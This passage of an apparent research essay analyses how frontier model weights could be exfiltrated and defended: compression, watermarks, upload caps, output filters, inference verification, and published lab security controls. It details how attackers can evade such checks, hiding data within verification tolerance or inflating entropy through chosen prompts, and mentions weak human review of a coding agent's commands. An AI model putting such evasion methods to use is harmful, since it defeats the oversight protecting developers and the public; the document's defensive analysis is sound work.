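| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.42 | 58.9 → 53.8 | 41.4 → 12.3 | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.03 | 70.7 → 65.8 | 71.2 → 46.9 | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.03 | 74.3 → 69.9 | 73.6 → 57.7 | 78% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.75 for the experts | 82.4 → 79.2 | 95.7 → 84.7 | 89% |

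Larger models lose less performance at a similar number of bits, which supports Brown and colleagues' guess about size, though Kimi-K2.5 also used more bits. Bonsai, the only model compressed to about the level of their best result, kept less than a fifth of its AIME score. Its MMLU score fell only from 73.0 to 57.8, so a buyer who looked at MMLU alone would badly overestimate how much of the model's ability was left.

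Mixture-of-experts models show the same weakness at small scale. *ProQuant* (2026) compressed two of them, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, to an average of 1.5 bits per expert weight. The compressed models averaged 67 and 61 on six tests that require written answers, compared with 81 for one of the uncompressed originals.

Compression harms long reasoning most because errors accumulate over thousands of tokens. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined the full reasoning output of 2-bit models and found repetitive loops, delayed answers and reasoning that never finished. The uncompressed Qwen3-1.7B finishes its reasoning on 99% of MATH-500 attempts, while the 2-bit versions Sukthanker and Cameron examined finished on between 55% and 88%. The problem nearly disappears at 14 billion parameters, where at least 96% of attempts finished.

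### How much retraining repairs

Repairing a compressed model by retraining it works, and is close to essential at very low precision. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) applied two 1-bit methods that involve no retraining to Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Several perplexity scores exceeded 100, which means the models were almost unusable. A method that retrained the models at low precision preserved much more of their ability, although a 7-billion-parameter model still scored 10 points below the original on average across accuracy tests.

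The training data also matters. Sukthanker and Cameron replaced a general mixture of text with one that was about 60% complete worked solutions, and trained for longer. At the same file size, the compressed Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 46.7 to 73.0, while the original model scored 91.2.

A thief who took only the compressed file would have trouble copying that method exactly. Throughout the retraining, it compares the compressed model's predictions with those of the uncompressed original, which the thief wouldn't have. Many of the worked solutions also came from the original. A thief who is also a customer could buy answers from the original and train on those, but that is a form of distillation, which can pass on some of a model's abilities without any theft of weights.

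### How many bits of knowledge a parameter holds

Compression has a limit, because a file can't hold more information than it has bits. Some researchers have tried to measure how much of a model's file is in use.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies. Because they had made up the facts at random, they knew how many bits of information the text contained and could calculate how many each model had learned. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 did not lower this figure, but rounding them to 4 with a standard method cut it to 0.7.

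*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random bit strings instead of biographies and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The two estimates differ partly because recalling a random string is a different task from learning a fact in a form that can be used to answer questions.

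Either figure explains why developers can go from 16 bits to 4 with so little loss, since most of a 16-bit file is unused capacity. Both also make the 160-fold claim hard to believe if it means keeping the knowledge stored in the model. At 0.1 bits per parameter, Llama-3-70B would fit into 7 billion bits, or 875 MB. By the 2-bit rule, a well-trained model with only 3.5 billion parameters can hold 7 billion bits of knowledge.

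The floor could be lower for a real model, though. These measurements come from small models trained to store as many facts as they could, and a real model may store far less than its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when a model had seen each fact only 100 times in training, it stored about 1 bit per parameter, half the usual amount. They also estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The 32-fold compressed file in the theft example has 900 billion bits, more than 60 times as many, so it could in principle hold all of that knowledge and much more.

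Existing methods don't get near the theoretical limit. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) repeated the biography experiment with models of 2.5 to 50 million parameters. The methods they tried for compressing a finished model preserved no measurable knowledge below 4 bits. Models trained from the start with only three possible values per weight kept between 36% and 6% of the knowledge of a 16-bit model, and the largest models kept the smallest share. The usual measure of training error showed much less damage. They traced the lost knowledge to unstable training rather than to a lack of room in the weights. A different training schedule multiplied the stored knowledge by 2.7 at 25 million parameters and by 4.3 at 50 million.

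Compression seems to remove rare knowledge first, at least in small models. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested whether 27 compressed models could define 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per parameter, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of the definitions they had previously got right, while most of those with more than 3 billion lost few. One small model could define "dirge" correctly at 16 bits. After compression it no longer recognised the word but still produced the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Perplexity was little help in detecting these losses, since two models with nearly the same increase in perplexity lost 3.6% and 43.6% of their definitions.

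How much the losses from compression matter to a thief depends on what the model is for. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared 93 open-weight models and found that knowledge of obscure facts rises steadily with the total number of parameters. Newer models don't store more of these facts per parameter, but small newer models match large older ones at reasoning. Reasoning may therefore need fewer bits than facts do, so although crude rounding damages it badly, the damage may be repairable. A thief can also look up public facts elsewhere, but obscure technical details found only in the developer's private training data would be harder to replace.

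### Weights that resist compression

Brown and colleagues also tried making weights harder to compress. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with an added penalty for correlations between the rows of each weight matrix, because numbers that look more random are harder to compress. This made compression 3% to 10% harder, a modest and noisy effect that was measured by weight error, not by the model's ability. Even at 10%, the 188-day theft would take 206 days, and the thief's chance of finishing would fall only from 83% to 81%.

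In *Towards Quantization-Adversarial Reparameterizations*, Ma tries a more drastic approach, rewriting the weights without any training so that the model works almost normally at full precision but fails once someone applies standard rounding. Ma is concerned about third parties who convert a model to run in ways its developer didn't intend. As a defence against theft, the approach has two drawbacks: developers want to round their own models to save on chips, and a thief could use a non-standard rounding method.

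Brown and colleagues also explain how an attacker can get around regular shuffling of the weights, the measure Greenblatt suggested. In the version they tested, the server changes pairs of matrices in ways that cancel out, so the product of each pair, and therefore the model's output, stays the same. The attacker can use that unchanged product to align the stolen pieces. Adding noise to the weights made the alignment nearly 50% less accurate and lowered the MMLU score by 6%, but Brown and colleagues expected a capable attacker to filter the noise out.

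### Watermarks that identify a stolen copy

The defence that did best in the paper can help trace a stolen copy but doesn't prevent theft. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights. The message can record when and on which server the copy was made, and an error-correcting code lets the owner read it even if some bits have changed. Adding the message took a tenth of a second on one data-centre chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong and the owner could still recover the whole message.

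This could be quite useful in insider cases. If every server's copy carries a different mark, investigators can trace a leaked file to the machine it came from and a rough date, which narrows down who had access. An employee who knows about the marks may also hesitate to take the weights.

This was a weak test, however. Brown and colleagues didn't try to remove the watermark, and the test used 1.2 million tokens of training, about 1/800 of what they used to repair their compressed model. A thief who compresses the weights to 1 bit each and retrains them might destroy the watermark without trying to.

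The owner also needs access to the stolen weights to read the message. This is possible with a leak like Miqu, which anyone could download, but not with a copy running on private servers. If the thief sells access to the model, the owner can still send it prompts. Li found that models which share weights tend to give the same wrong answers about obscure facts, and used this to tell related models from independent ones without seeing the weights. Heavy compression might weaken that signal too, since it damages recall of obscure facts.

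## Experiments: making legitimate traffic smaller and checking it

Compressing the weights shortens the time a thief needs to upload them. A defender can lengthen it again by reducing the other two quantities in the formula, the upload limit and the share of it that a thief can use. If customers' answers take up less data, the company can lower the limit without cutting anyone off. Checking the answers for tampering also reduces the share a thief can use.

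Greenblatt's proposal for Redwood Research already included compressing the answers. Text written by a chatbot can be losslessly compressed more than tenfold, compared with perhaps two- to fourfold compression for the weights of a 4-bit model.

### Sending only what the other end can't predict

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Two computers running the same model on the same text get the same probabilities, so the sender needs very little data to transmit words that the receiver's model also rates as likely. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) explains the standard technique, which is to feed the probabilities into a method called arithmetic coding. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits, one at 50% takes 1 bit, and one at 0.1%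 takes about 10.

A computer inside the boundary would compress each answer, and a computer outside would restore it for the customer. Both computers need the same model, so the company should use one whose theft would do it little harm.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, researchers from Harvard, Cambridge and Anthropic used Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, to compress real chatbot conversations sorted into ten topics. The compressed text took up 18% of its original size, counting the original at about 15 bits per token. They then trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, for each topic. With the right adapter, the compressed text took up 9% of its original size, or about 1.4 bits per token.

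Choosing the right adapter mattered little, because even an adapter for the wrong topic has learned a good deal about how chatbots write. Software that guessed the topic from the customer's prompt was right only 55% of the time, yet the ratio rose only to 0.10.

On Wikipedia articles, adapters reduced the compression ratio only from 0.176 to 0.148. The paper's conclusion that chatbot text is about twice as compressible as Wikipedia is based on comparing chatbot results with adapters to Wikipedia results without them. Without adapters, the two kinds of text compress almost equally well. Most of the advantage therefore comes from training the adapters on similar conversations, which a company with its own logs can do.

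The two computers must compute exactly the same probabilities. Small rounding differences between chips can make the receiver decode one token wrongly, and then everything after it. One remedy is to send a few extra "helper bits" that keep the two computers synchronized. In a test on 90 transcripts, this method used 0.75 bits per token, against a theoretical minimum of 0.45. The researchers still describe reliable compression across different machines as an open problem.

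Computing cost is another obstacle. *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (2026) cites an economic analysis in which this kind of compression takes years to pay for itself at current prices. But a company might accept that loss to protect a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Shorter answers

Customers rarely need one exact sequence of words, so a company can send even less data by shortening the answer. The researchers had Opus, the largest model in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, solve competition maths problems and then rewrite its solutions as succinctly as possible. The original solutions compressed to 0.073 of their size. The compressed rewrites came to 0.039 of the original size, or 0.034 when the researchers made ten and kept the smallest. The rewrites were about a quarter of the length, but the compressed size fell only by about half because stock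 phrases such as "Step 1" had already compressed to almost nothing.

Accuracy on the maths problems stayed at about 70%. The researchers did not test whether the short versions were as clear, and a student who wanted the working explained might well be worse off.

The table applies these ratios to the earlier example of a 0.5 TB daily limit. It assumes that the company lowers the limit in proportion and that the thief can use all of it.

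| How answers leave | Compressed-to-original ratio | Daily upload limit | Time to send 2 TB of weights | Time to send 125 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 500 GB | 4 days | 6 hours |
| Small shared model | 0.18 | 90 GB | 22 days | 33 hours |
| Shared model with topic adapters | 0.09 | 45 GB | 44 days | 2.8 days |
| Succinct rewrite, then compressed | About 0.03 | 15 GB | 133 days | 8 days |

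A company that already compresses its traffic with ordinary tools would gain less. Those tools reached compression ratios of 0.36 to 0.49 on one set of conversations, so switching to a language model with adapters would lower the limit about four- or fivefold rather than elevenfold. The bottom row comes from maths and programming answers, and general conversation may compress less well. None of the tests covered pictures, sound or video.

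### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method in the paper resembles the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude 4.5 family, runs outside the boundary and drafts a solution. It then writes ten yes-or-no questions about the draft, such as whether a certain step is correct. Opus, running inside the boundary, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution.

The inner servers can run their own copy of Haiku to reproduce its questions, so they don't have to cross the boundary. Only the ten answers leave, at one bit each, compared with about 18,000 bits for a full Opus solution to a problem from the AIME mathematics competition.

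The researchers tried this on problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not. With ten answers from Opus, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. As a control, they had Haiku answer its own questions, which gave it the same extra time to think but no information from Opus.

| Test | Problems | Solved when Haiku answered its own questions | Solved when Opus answered |
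|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 29% | 28% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 36% | 38% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 7% | 8% |

The first five tests are the ones the paper classes as easier. The highest figure, 72%, rests on only 12 problems.

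Haiku did nearly as well alone on most of these tests, and better on two. Across all 557 problems, it solved about 107 with its own answers and about 118 with answers from Opus. Most of the improvement therefore came from Haiku checking its own work, which requires no data from the protected model. The transcripts are consistent with this, since Opus had answered "yes" to every question in 31% of the problems that Haiku went on to solve.

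Even the small advantage from Opus may be overstated. According to the paper's main text, Opus had the correct answer when it replied, but an appendix says the main results used Opus's own solution. In a variant without the correct answer, Haiku solved an average of 22.0% of the problems it had initially failed when it had Opus's help, and 21.9% when it didn't. That variant also stopped early if a judging model approved, so the missing answer may not be the only cause of the smaller gap. Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small, inconsistent gains.

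The quality of the questions seems to limit Haiku more than their number. When Opus also wrote the questions, Haiku solved 52% of the programming problems instead of 38%. But Haiku can't predict the questions Opus writes, so the questions would have to be sent too, and they take up far more than ten bits.

Roy Rinberg, who led the work, has said that the question method is not ready for production because it succeeds on only some answers. The paper therefore proposes trying a short rewrite when the questions fail, then lossless compression if the rewrite also fails. These fallbacks would largely determine the upload limit. If ten bits were enough for half of all answers and the rest were sent at a compression ratio of 0.09, the average ratio would still be about 0.045.

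### Stricter limits for stronger models

If the method became reliable, a company could put its most capable model behind the strictest upload limit and let it send out only yes-or-no answers, while a weaker "gateway" model behind a looser limit wrote the text that customers see. With ten of these one-bit answers per request, 100 million requests a day would produce 125 MB. A thief who used that entire allowance would need about 44 years to send out 2 TB of weights, or nearly three years for a 125 GB version.

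The gateway model would be easier to steal, so layering makes sense only if losing it would do much less harm than losing the strongest model. The paper acknowledges this and says that layers might offer no benefit if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous. Customers would also get their answers from the gateway model with a little help, and the evidence so far suggests that this is a poor substitute for the strongest model.

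A company could build a lossless version of the layers sooner. The strongest model would write the full answer, and each layer would pass it on in compressed form. This would preserve the answer's quality but give up most of the reduction in traffic.

### Filtering text that looks unnatural

Compressing legitimate traffic allows a lower upload limit, but a thief could still use the whole limit to send weights. Karvonen, in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed running a small language model over everything that leaves the servers. The filter would block or flag text with high perplexity, which is text the model predicts poorly. Weights sent as text would look like gibberish, so their perplexity would be high.

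The filter could be wrong quite often and still be useful. If 100 MB of flagged text got through every day, a thief using that text would need 20,000 days to send 2 TB. The company could also run the filter after sending the answers so that customers wouldn't have to wait, but it would then detect a theft without blocking it.

Karvonen did the arithmetic for the idea but did not test it, and expected images and sound to be harder to filter. The main weakness is that this kind of filter could miss data hidden in text that reads normally.

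### Re-running a sample of the answers

A more thorough check compares each answer with what the model should have produced. A model picks its tokens partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second computer should arrive at nearly the same answer. Rinberg also led the design of a scheme based on this, which is where the 0.5% usable share in the earlier example of a 1 TB model comes from. It works like this:

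1. The company logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed.
2. A separate verification server, which the company trusts, picks a random sample from the log.
3. It feeds each prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and estimates, token by token, whether the model could have picked that token with that seed.
4. It flags tokens that the model would not have picked, and the security team investigates any pattern.

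The server can process the finished answer in a single pass instead of generating it again. This uses the hardware roughly three to five times more efficiently than generating the text did.

However, honest runs differ slightly. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on the chip and on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. In the designers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched on a second run. The verification server therefore has to accept differences that rounding could explain, and a thief could use them to hide some stolen data.

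The designers measured how much hidden data a thief could still send in checked text, using 500 real prompts and four open-weight models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B, it was less than 0.5% of what the text could carry unchecked, which makes a theft more than 200 times slower. The 0.5% figure is an upper bound and is generous to the thief, because it assumes that an outside accomplice knows the seed and has the model's exact probabilities. Qwen3-30B is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3, and nobody has published the same measurement for a frontier model.

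The false-positive rate needs more care than the headline figure suggests. The scheme has two levels of alarm, "suspicious" and "dangerous", and the headline rate of under 0.01% counts only honest tokens that it wrongly marks as dangerous. The designers let it mark up to another 0.5% as suspicious. Both rates are per token, and an answer has many tokens. If errors are independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens has up to a 5% chance of containing a false "dangerous" token:

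1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.05

If each token has a 0.5% chance of being flagged as "suspicious", about 92% of such answers would contain at least one flagged token. A company can't treat each flag as an attempted theft, so it has to look for accounts or machines that collect too many flags.

There is no settled way to add up the flags, because a thief might use one account heavily or thousands lightly, so the designers left the choice to each company. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies statistical tests that let an investigator keep checking as evidence comes in without raising the overall rate of false alarms.

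### A weaker bound when the thief controls the prompts

The 200-fold slowdown is for ordinary prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) found that an attacker who controls the prompts can roughly double the data leaked per token. This reduced the slowdown to between 60- and 118-fold across six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An insider could control prompts through an accomplice with a customer account, so the lower range is safer for planning.

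| Slowdown from verification | Usable share | 2 TB at 0.5 TB a day | 125 GB at 0.5 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 days | 6 hours |
| 60-fold | 1.7% | 240 days | 15 days |
| 118-fold | 0.85% | 472 days | 30 days |
| 200-fold | 0.5% | 800 days | 50 days |

Verification still works well against a thief who takes the full 2 TB, but it delays one who takes the 125 GB version by two to seven weeks. Kezins recommends adjusting the tolerance to the model's uncertainty at each token instead of using one threshold for all text.

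The gains from verification and lossless compression don't multiply, at least against a thief who hides data inside answers. Suppose a company sends out 1 TB of text a day and verification limits hidden data to 0.5% of that, or 5 GB. Compressing the text to 90 GB preserves everything in it, including the hidden data, so the thief still gets 5 GB a day. The company can lower its upload limit by a factor of eleven, but the share of that limit the thief can use rises from 0.5% to 5.6%. Compression does help against a thief who gets around the checks and sends the weights directly.

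### What verification costs

Checking a sample is cheap. If a thief has altered 1% of all answers, 460 randomly chosen ones have a 99% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99^460 ≈ 0.99

One altered answer may not look odd enough to prove anything, so the designers aimed to catch at least 1,000 of them. They estimated that a company would need about one verification chip for every 200,000 chips that serve customers. A thief who alters fewer answers forces the company to check more, but also takes longer to get the weights out.

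Checking a sample of answers can reveal a theft in progress but doesn't block any particular answer. To block answers, the company would have to check every one before sending it. With checking three to five times as efficient as writing, this might add a fifth to a third to the computing bill, and customers would wait longer.

The company could also remove the rounding differences by forcing its servers to do every calculation in the same order. Any mismatch would then indicate a fault or tampering, and a thief would have no tolerance to exploit. The designers cite a slowdown of about 60% for current methods, which is a lot to add to every answer.

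A company might install verification for reasons unrelated to theft, because the same comparison also reveals software bugs and servers running a more heavily rounded version of the model than customers are paying for.

### Who has to be trusted

Verification moves much of the trust from the servers that answer customers to the system that checks them. The scheme is meant to work even if a thief completely controls the answering servers. But it assumes that the log is complete and unaltered, that nobody can predict which answers the verification server will check, that the thief cannot influence the seeds, and that every outgoing message answers a logged request.

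An outside hacker would have to break into a second, better-protected system to undermine these assumptions, but an insider who administers that system may already have access. The designers suggest logs that show any later change, simple verification code whose changes are easy to review, and several verification servers run by independent teams. With separate teams, one dishonest administrator could not switch off every check. This may be hard for small companies, where the few people who understand the serving software well enough to verify it are likely to be the ones who run it.

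The verification server also needs its own copy of the weights, which must be guarded too. But the server's upload limit can be very low, because it only has to report which answers failed. At 1 MB a day, sending 2 TB would take more than 5,000 years.

These measures don't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive, a case Karvonen excluded by assuming perfect physical security. They also don't cover backups or copies at partner companies unless each site enforces the same limit and verifies its own traffic. A cloud provider's technician with access to an unmonitored copy would not need to hide data in the model's answers to customers.

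## Controls in use and in published standards

How long it takes to steal weights over the network depends on how low the company sets its upload limit. Anthropic has described its limits in more detail than its main rivals have, but it has not published a figure in bytes per day.

### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

Anthropic announced the limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model needed stricter protections, because it did clearly better than earlier models on tests related to biological and other weapons. It therefore applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which combine filters on the model's answers with more than 100 new security controls.

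Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls that restrict data leaving the computing environments that hold the weights. The reasoning resembles Greenblatt's, and Anthropic wants the delay they cause to help even against an attacker who has broken into much of the rest of the company. Security systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual.

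Limiting outgoing data also has a benefit that doesn't depend on file size. To set its limits, Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving its systems and why, and it reports that this work improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A company that knows its normal traffic is more likely to notice when someone steals a code base or a model.

Anthropic expected "over time" to reach limits low enough that removing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, so it evidently hadn't reached them yet. It called this control more experimental than the others, most of which follow established practice elsewhere. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as a step towards that.

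By February 2026 Anthropic had dropped the word "preliminary", but it claimed only that the limits make a theft slower and easier to detect. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's August 2026 risk report includes the same control. These descriptions fit a wide range of limits, since even a cap that lets a whole model out within an hour would slow a theft compared with an unrestricted data-centre connection.

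### The other nine controls

The February report lists nine more controls that protect the weights. Most hinder an outsider with a stolen password more than an engineer with a company laptop, a valid login and a legitimate reason for access. The last column below is inferred from Anthropic's short descriptions of the controls.

| Control | How it works | Obstacle to an engineer with approved access |
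|---|---|---|
| Second approval | A colleague has to approve each request for the weights | Substantial, if the colleague is alert |
| Storage restrictions | Cloud rules refuse to write weights outside the security perimeter | Substantial, unless the engineer can change the rules |
| Central monitoring | Software collects logs and flags unusual patterns | Depends on how fast someone responds |
| Network segmentation | Barriers separate more and less sensitive systems | Moderate |
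| Approved devices | Only company-managed machines can log in to systems with weights | Moderate, since it rules out a personal computer |
| Approved software | Employee devices run only programs on a list | Moderate |
| Hardware security keys | Logging in takes a physical token | Little, since the engineer has one |
| Hourly login | Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour | Little |
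| Approved locations | Systems reject sensitive operations from unknown networks | Little |

Requiring a new login every hour can strengthen an upload limit against outsiders who steal a session. Under a cap of 0.5 TB a day, an outsider with one stolen session could send about 21 GB before it expires, or 1% of a 2 TB model. The engineer, however, can log in again and continue uploading.

The second approval does the most against a lone insider. Anthropic's 2025 account says that anyone who needs the weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get another person's permission at the time. The permission then expires automatically. Nevo's example of 50 employees, each with a 2% chance of being willing to steal, gives a rough idea of how much this could help. If one willing person is enough, the chance of a theft is about 64%. If a theft needs two willing people, it falls to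 26%:

1 − 0.98^50 − (50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49) ≈ 0.26

The rule helps far more when willing thieves are rare. With a 0.1% chance for each employee, the figures are 4.9% and 0.12%, a fortyfold reduction. (The calculation treats the employees as independent and assumes that two willing people would find each other.)

A thief doesn't need an accomplice, though, if the approver isn't paying attention. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes this problem among employees who use the company's coding agent and are often asked to approve its commands. Their reviews seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, most likely because nearly every command is harmless and people stop being careful. Requests for weights are probably rarer and come with a written reason, so approvers may check them more carefully. But a false reason from a trusted colleague is harder to spot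 than a strange command.

Anthropic's published list of ten controls doesn't include a ban on removable media. Anthropic does mention layered office security, laptops from vetted suppliers and secure destruction of old media. It may well block USB ports without saying so publicly, but the list gives little indication of how it handles portable drives.

### The insiders that ASL-3 leaves out

Under the 2025 standard, ASL-3 is supposed to resist criminals, activists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights and can't request it. It is not supposed to resist "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it, or any employee working for a state.

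Anthropic says version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which widened this exclusion, took effect on 14 May 2025. Claude Opus 4 came out eight days later. Greenblatt objected at the time that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders, or states with the most advanced attacks, would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. According to ai.rud.is, the August report still excludes both groups from its scope and adds that no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed to stop them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi complained that this is no longer good enough, because the company now has an unreleased model whose theft would be extremely bad.

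It is unclear how many people the exclusion covers. If only a few dozen engineers can request the weights, ASL-3 is meant to protect against nearly everyone at the company. If any employee can request them and wait for a colleague's approval, every employee is, on a literal reading, a sophisticated insider.

An upload limit still applies to people outside the official scope, because it counts bytes no matter who sends them. But Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls as a whole would stop such a person.

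Anthropic does think the industry should aim higher. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) says that once AI can do the work of large research teams, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy mentions controls on everyone up to the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this recommendation on its own, because it thinks one careful company can't make the whole industry safe. It thinks AI could plausibly reach that threshold as soon as early 2027.

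### The dispute over cloud partners

Anthropic's models also run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who heads a non-profit that runs online forums on AI safety, argued that this probably broke the company's own policy. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams, but senior staff at the cloud companies, some of which compete directly with it, control the buildings and machines that store the weights. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop them if they decided to take a model.

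Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds, and has made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

The 2025 account supports part of that reply. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review, protections against insider threats, audit logs and approval for access. But Habryka doubted that any such controls would hold against the people who own the hardware, and a list of requirements can't show whether they would.

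The wording of Anthropic's policy leaves it unclear whether the promise covers theft by cloud staff. Its list of insiders refers to "internal employees", which does not describe a technician at Google. If cloud staff don't count as insiders, the promise is very demanding, because the exclusion for sophisticated insiders doesn't obviously apply to them, and a cloud company that organised a theft would look like a corporate espionage team, which the standard covers. If they do count as insiders, those with access to the servers fall outside the standard.

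My reading of the exchange would be more favourable to Anthropic if it had published how encryption works at partner sites, but

 it has good security reasons to keep such details private.

The number of sites is also growing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic gives this as one reason protecting weights will get harder, since new computing capacity keeps coming from providers whose security is uneven. Anthropic is also building its own data centres, and in October 2026 it added goals for their physical security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans. The roadmap's target is to achieve a strong majority of the company's planned security improvements by July 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

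### What other developers have disclosed

OpenAI said in June 2024 that the storage for sensitive weights in its research systems was not directly exposed to the internet, that more than one person had to approve access, and that outgoing traffic could go only to destinations on a list. It withheld the details of how it detects intruders. By July 2025, according to press reports, it had a "deny by default" rule for outgoing connections and had moved some of its technology onto isolated machines.

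A list of permitted destinations stops someone from sending even a small file to an unknown server, so unlike an upload limit, it also protects code and documents. But it doesn't limit how much data goes to a permitted destination. Ding uploaded files to a cloud service run by his own employer, and a list that included that service would have allowed the uploads. A company needs both controls, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention a cap on volume.

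Google DeepMind has published security targets, but not which controls protect its model weights today. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends security in line with RAND's levels, which run from 1 to 5: level 2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it.

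xAI's framework of August 2025 states that its security is sufficient to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. In the same month, xAI discovered the copying that it accuses Li of. He was an employee, not a state, so if the allegation is true and the code counts as critical information, the statement was too confident.

### RAND's levels and the draft for level 5

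RAND defined its five security levels in 2024 by the attackers each should withstand.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
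| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Level 3 covers insiders. ASL-3 is easy to confuse with it because they share a number, but ASL-3 leaves out the insiders with the most access. The July 2026 policy treats level 4 as roughly the right standard for AI that could automate research or replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons.

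For the near term, RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, letting fewer people read them, running an insider-threat programme, and making it harder to copy the weights through a model's interfaces. To defend against the strongest attackers, it recommends completely isolated networks, frequent inspection of devices, and physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, which use the size of the file as a defence.

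The SL5 Task Force has since drafted a standard for level 5 that calls for hardware to enforce the rate limits around the servers that hold the weights. To raise such a limit, someone has to go to the building and change the equipment, which other people are likely to notice.

RAND based these recommendations mostly on judgement, drawing on expert interviews and records of past attacks. Nobody has compared companies at different security levels to see which ones lose fewer models, and this would hardly be possible with so few companies and no confirmed thefts of closed weights. Some parts of the recommendations have better support. The time needed to send a file under a fixed upload cap can be calculated from the file size and the cap, and researchers have measured how much data a thief can hide in a model's answers when a second computer checks them.

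In October, Anthropic reported a prototype related to that last idea. It runs on the company's production systems and checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company also signs all of its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one rare and harmless fault. This work is meant to detect tampering with models, not to stop weights from leaving, but a system for stopping them would use much of the same machinery. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how much hidden data would get past the check.

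### Large transfers that a company needs

An upload limit is not easy to set because, besides sending answers to customers, developers need to move out data that is at least as large as the weights. The table uses a model with 1 trillion parameters and a limit of 0.5 TB a day.

| Data | Size | Time at 0.5 TB a day |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 4 days |
| Copies for ten data centres | 20 TB | 40 days |
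| One full backup from the middle of training | 14 TB | 28 days |
| Internal activity for 1 million tokens | 3.2 TB | 6.4 days |

No company would wait 40 days to launch a model, so new copies have to bypass the limit. A company can open a separate channel for each delivery, which requires two approvals, leads to one named destination and closes automatically afterwards. It can also encrypt the file so that only approved hardware at the destination can read it, or send a drive by courier. Each of these adds some time to every release. A thief who can redirect one approved delivery gets the whole model at full speed, so checking the destination matters more here than any cap.

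Another approach is to treat all the data centres and the private lines between them as one protected area, and to limit only what leaves it. Copies can then move freely among the sites without delaying releases. But the weights are only as safe as the least secure site, which makes this a poor choice if some of the sites belong to other companies.

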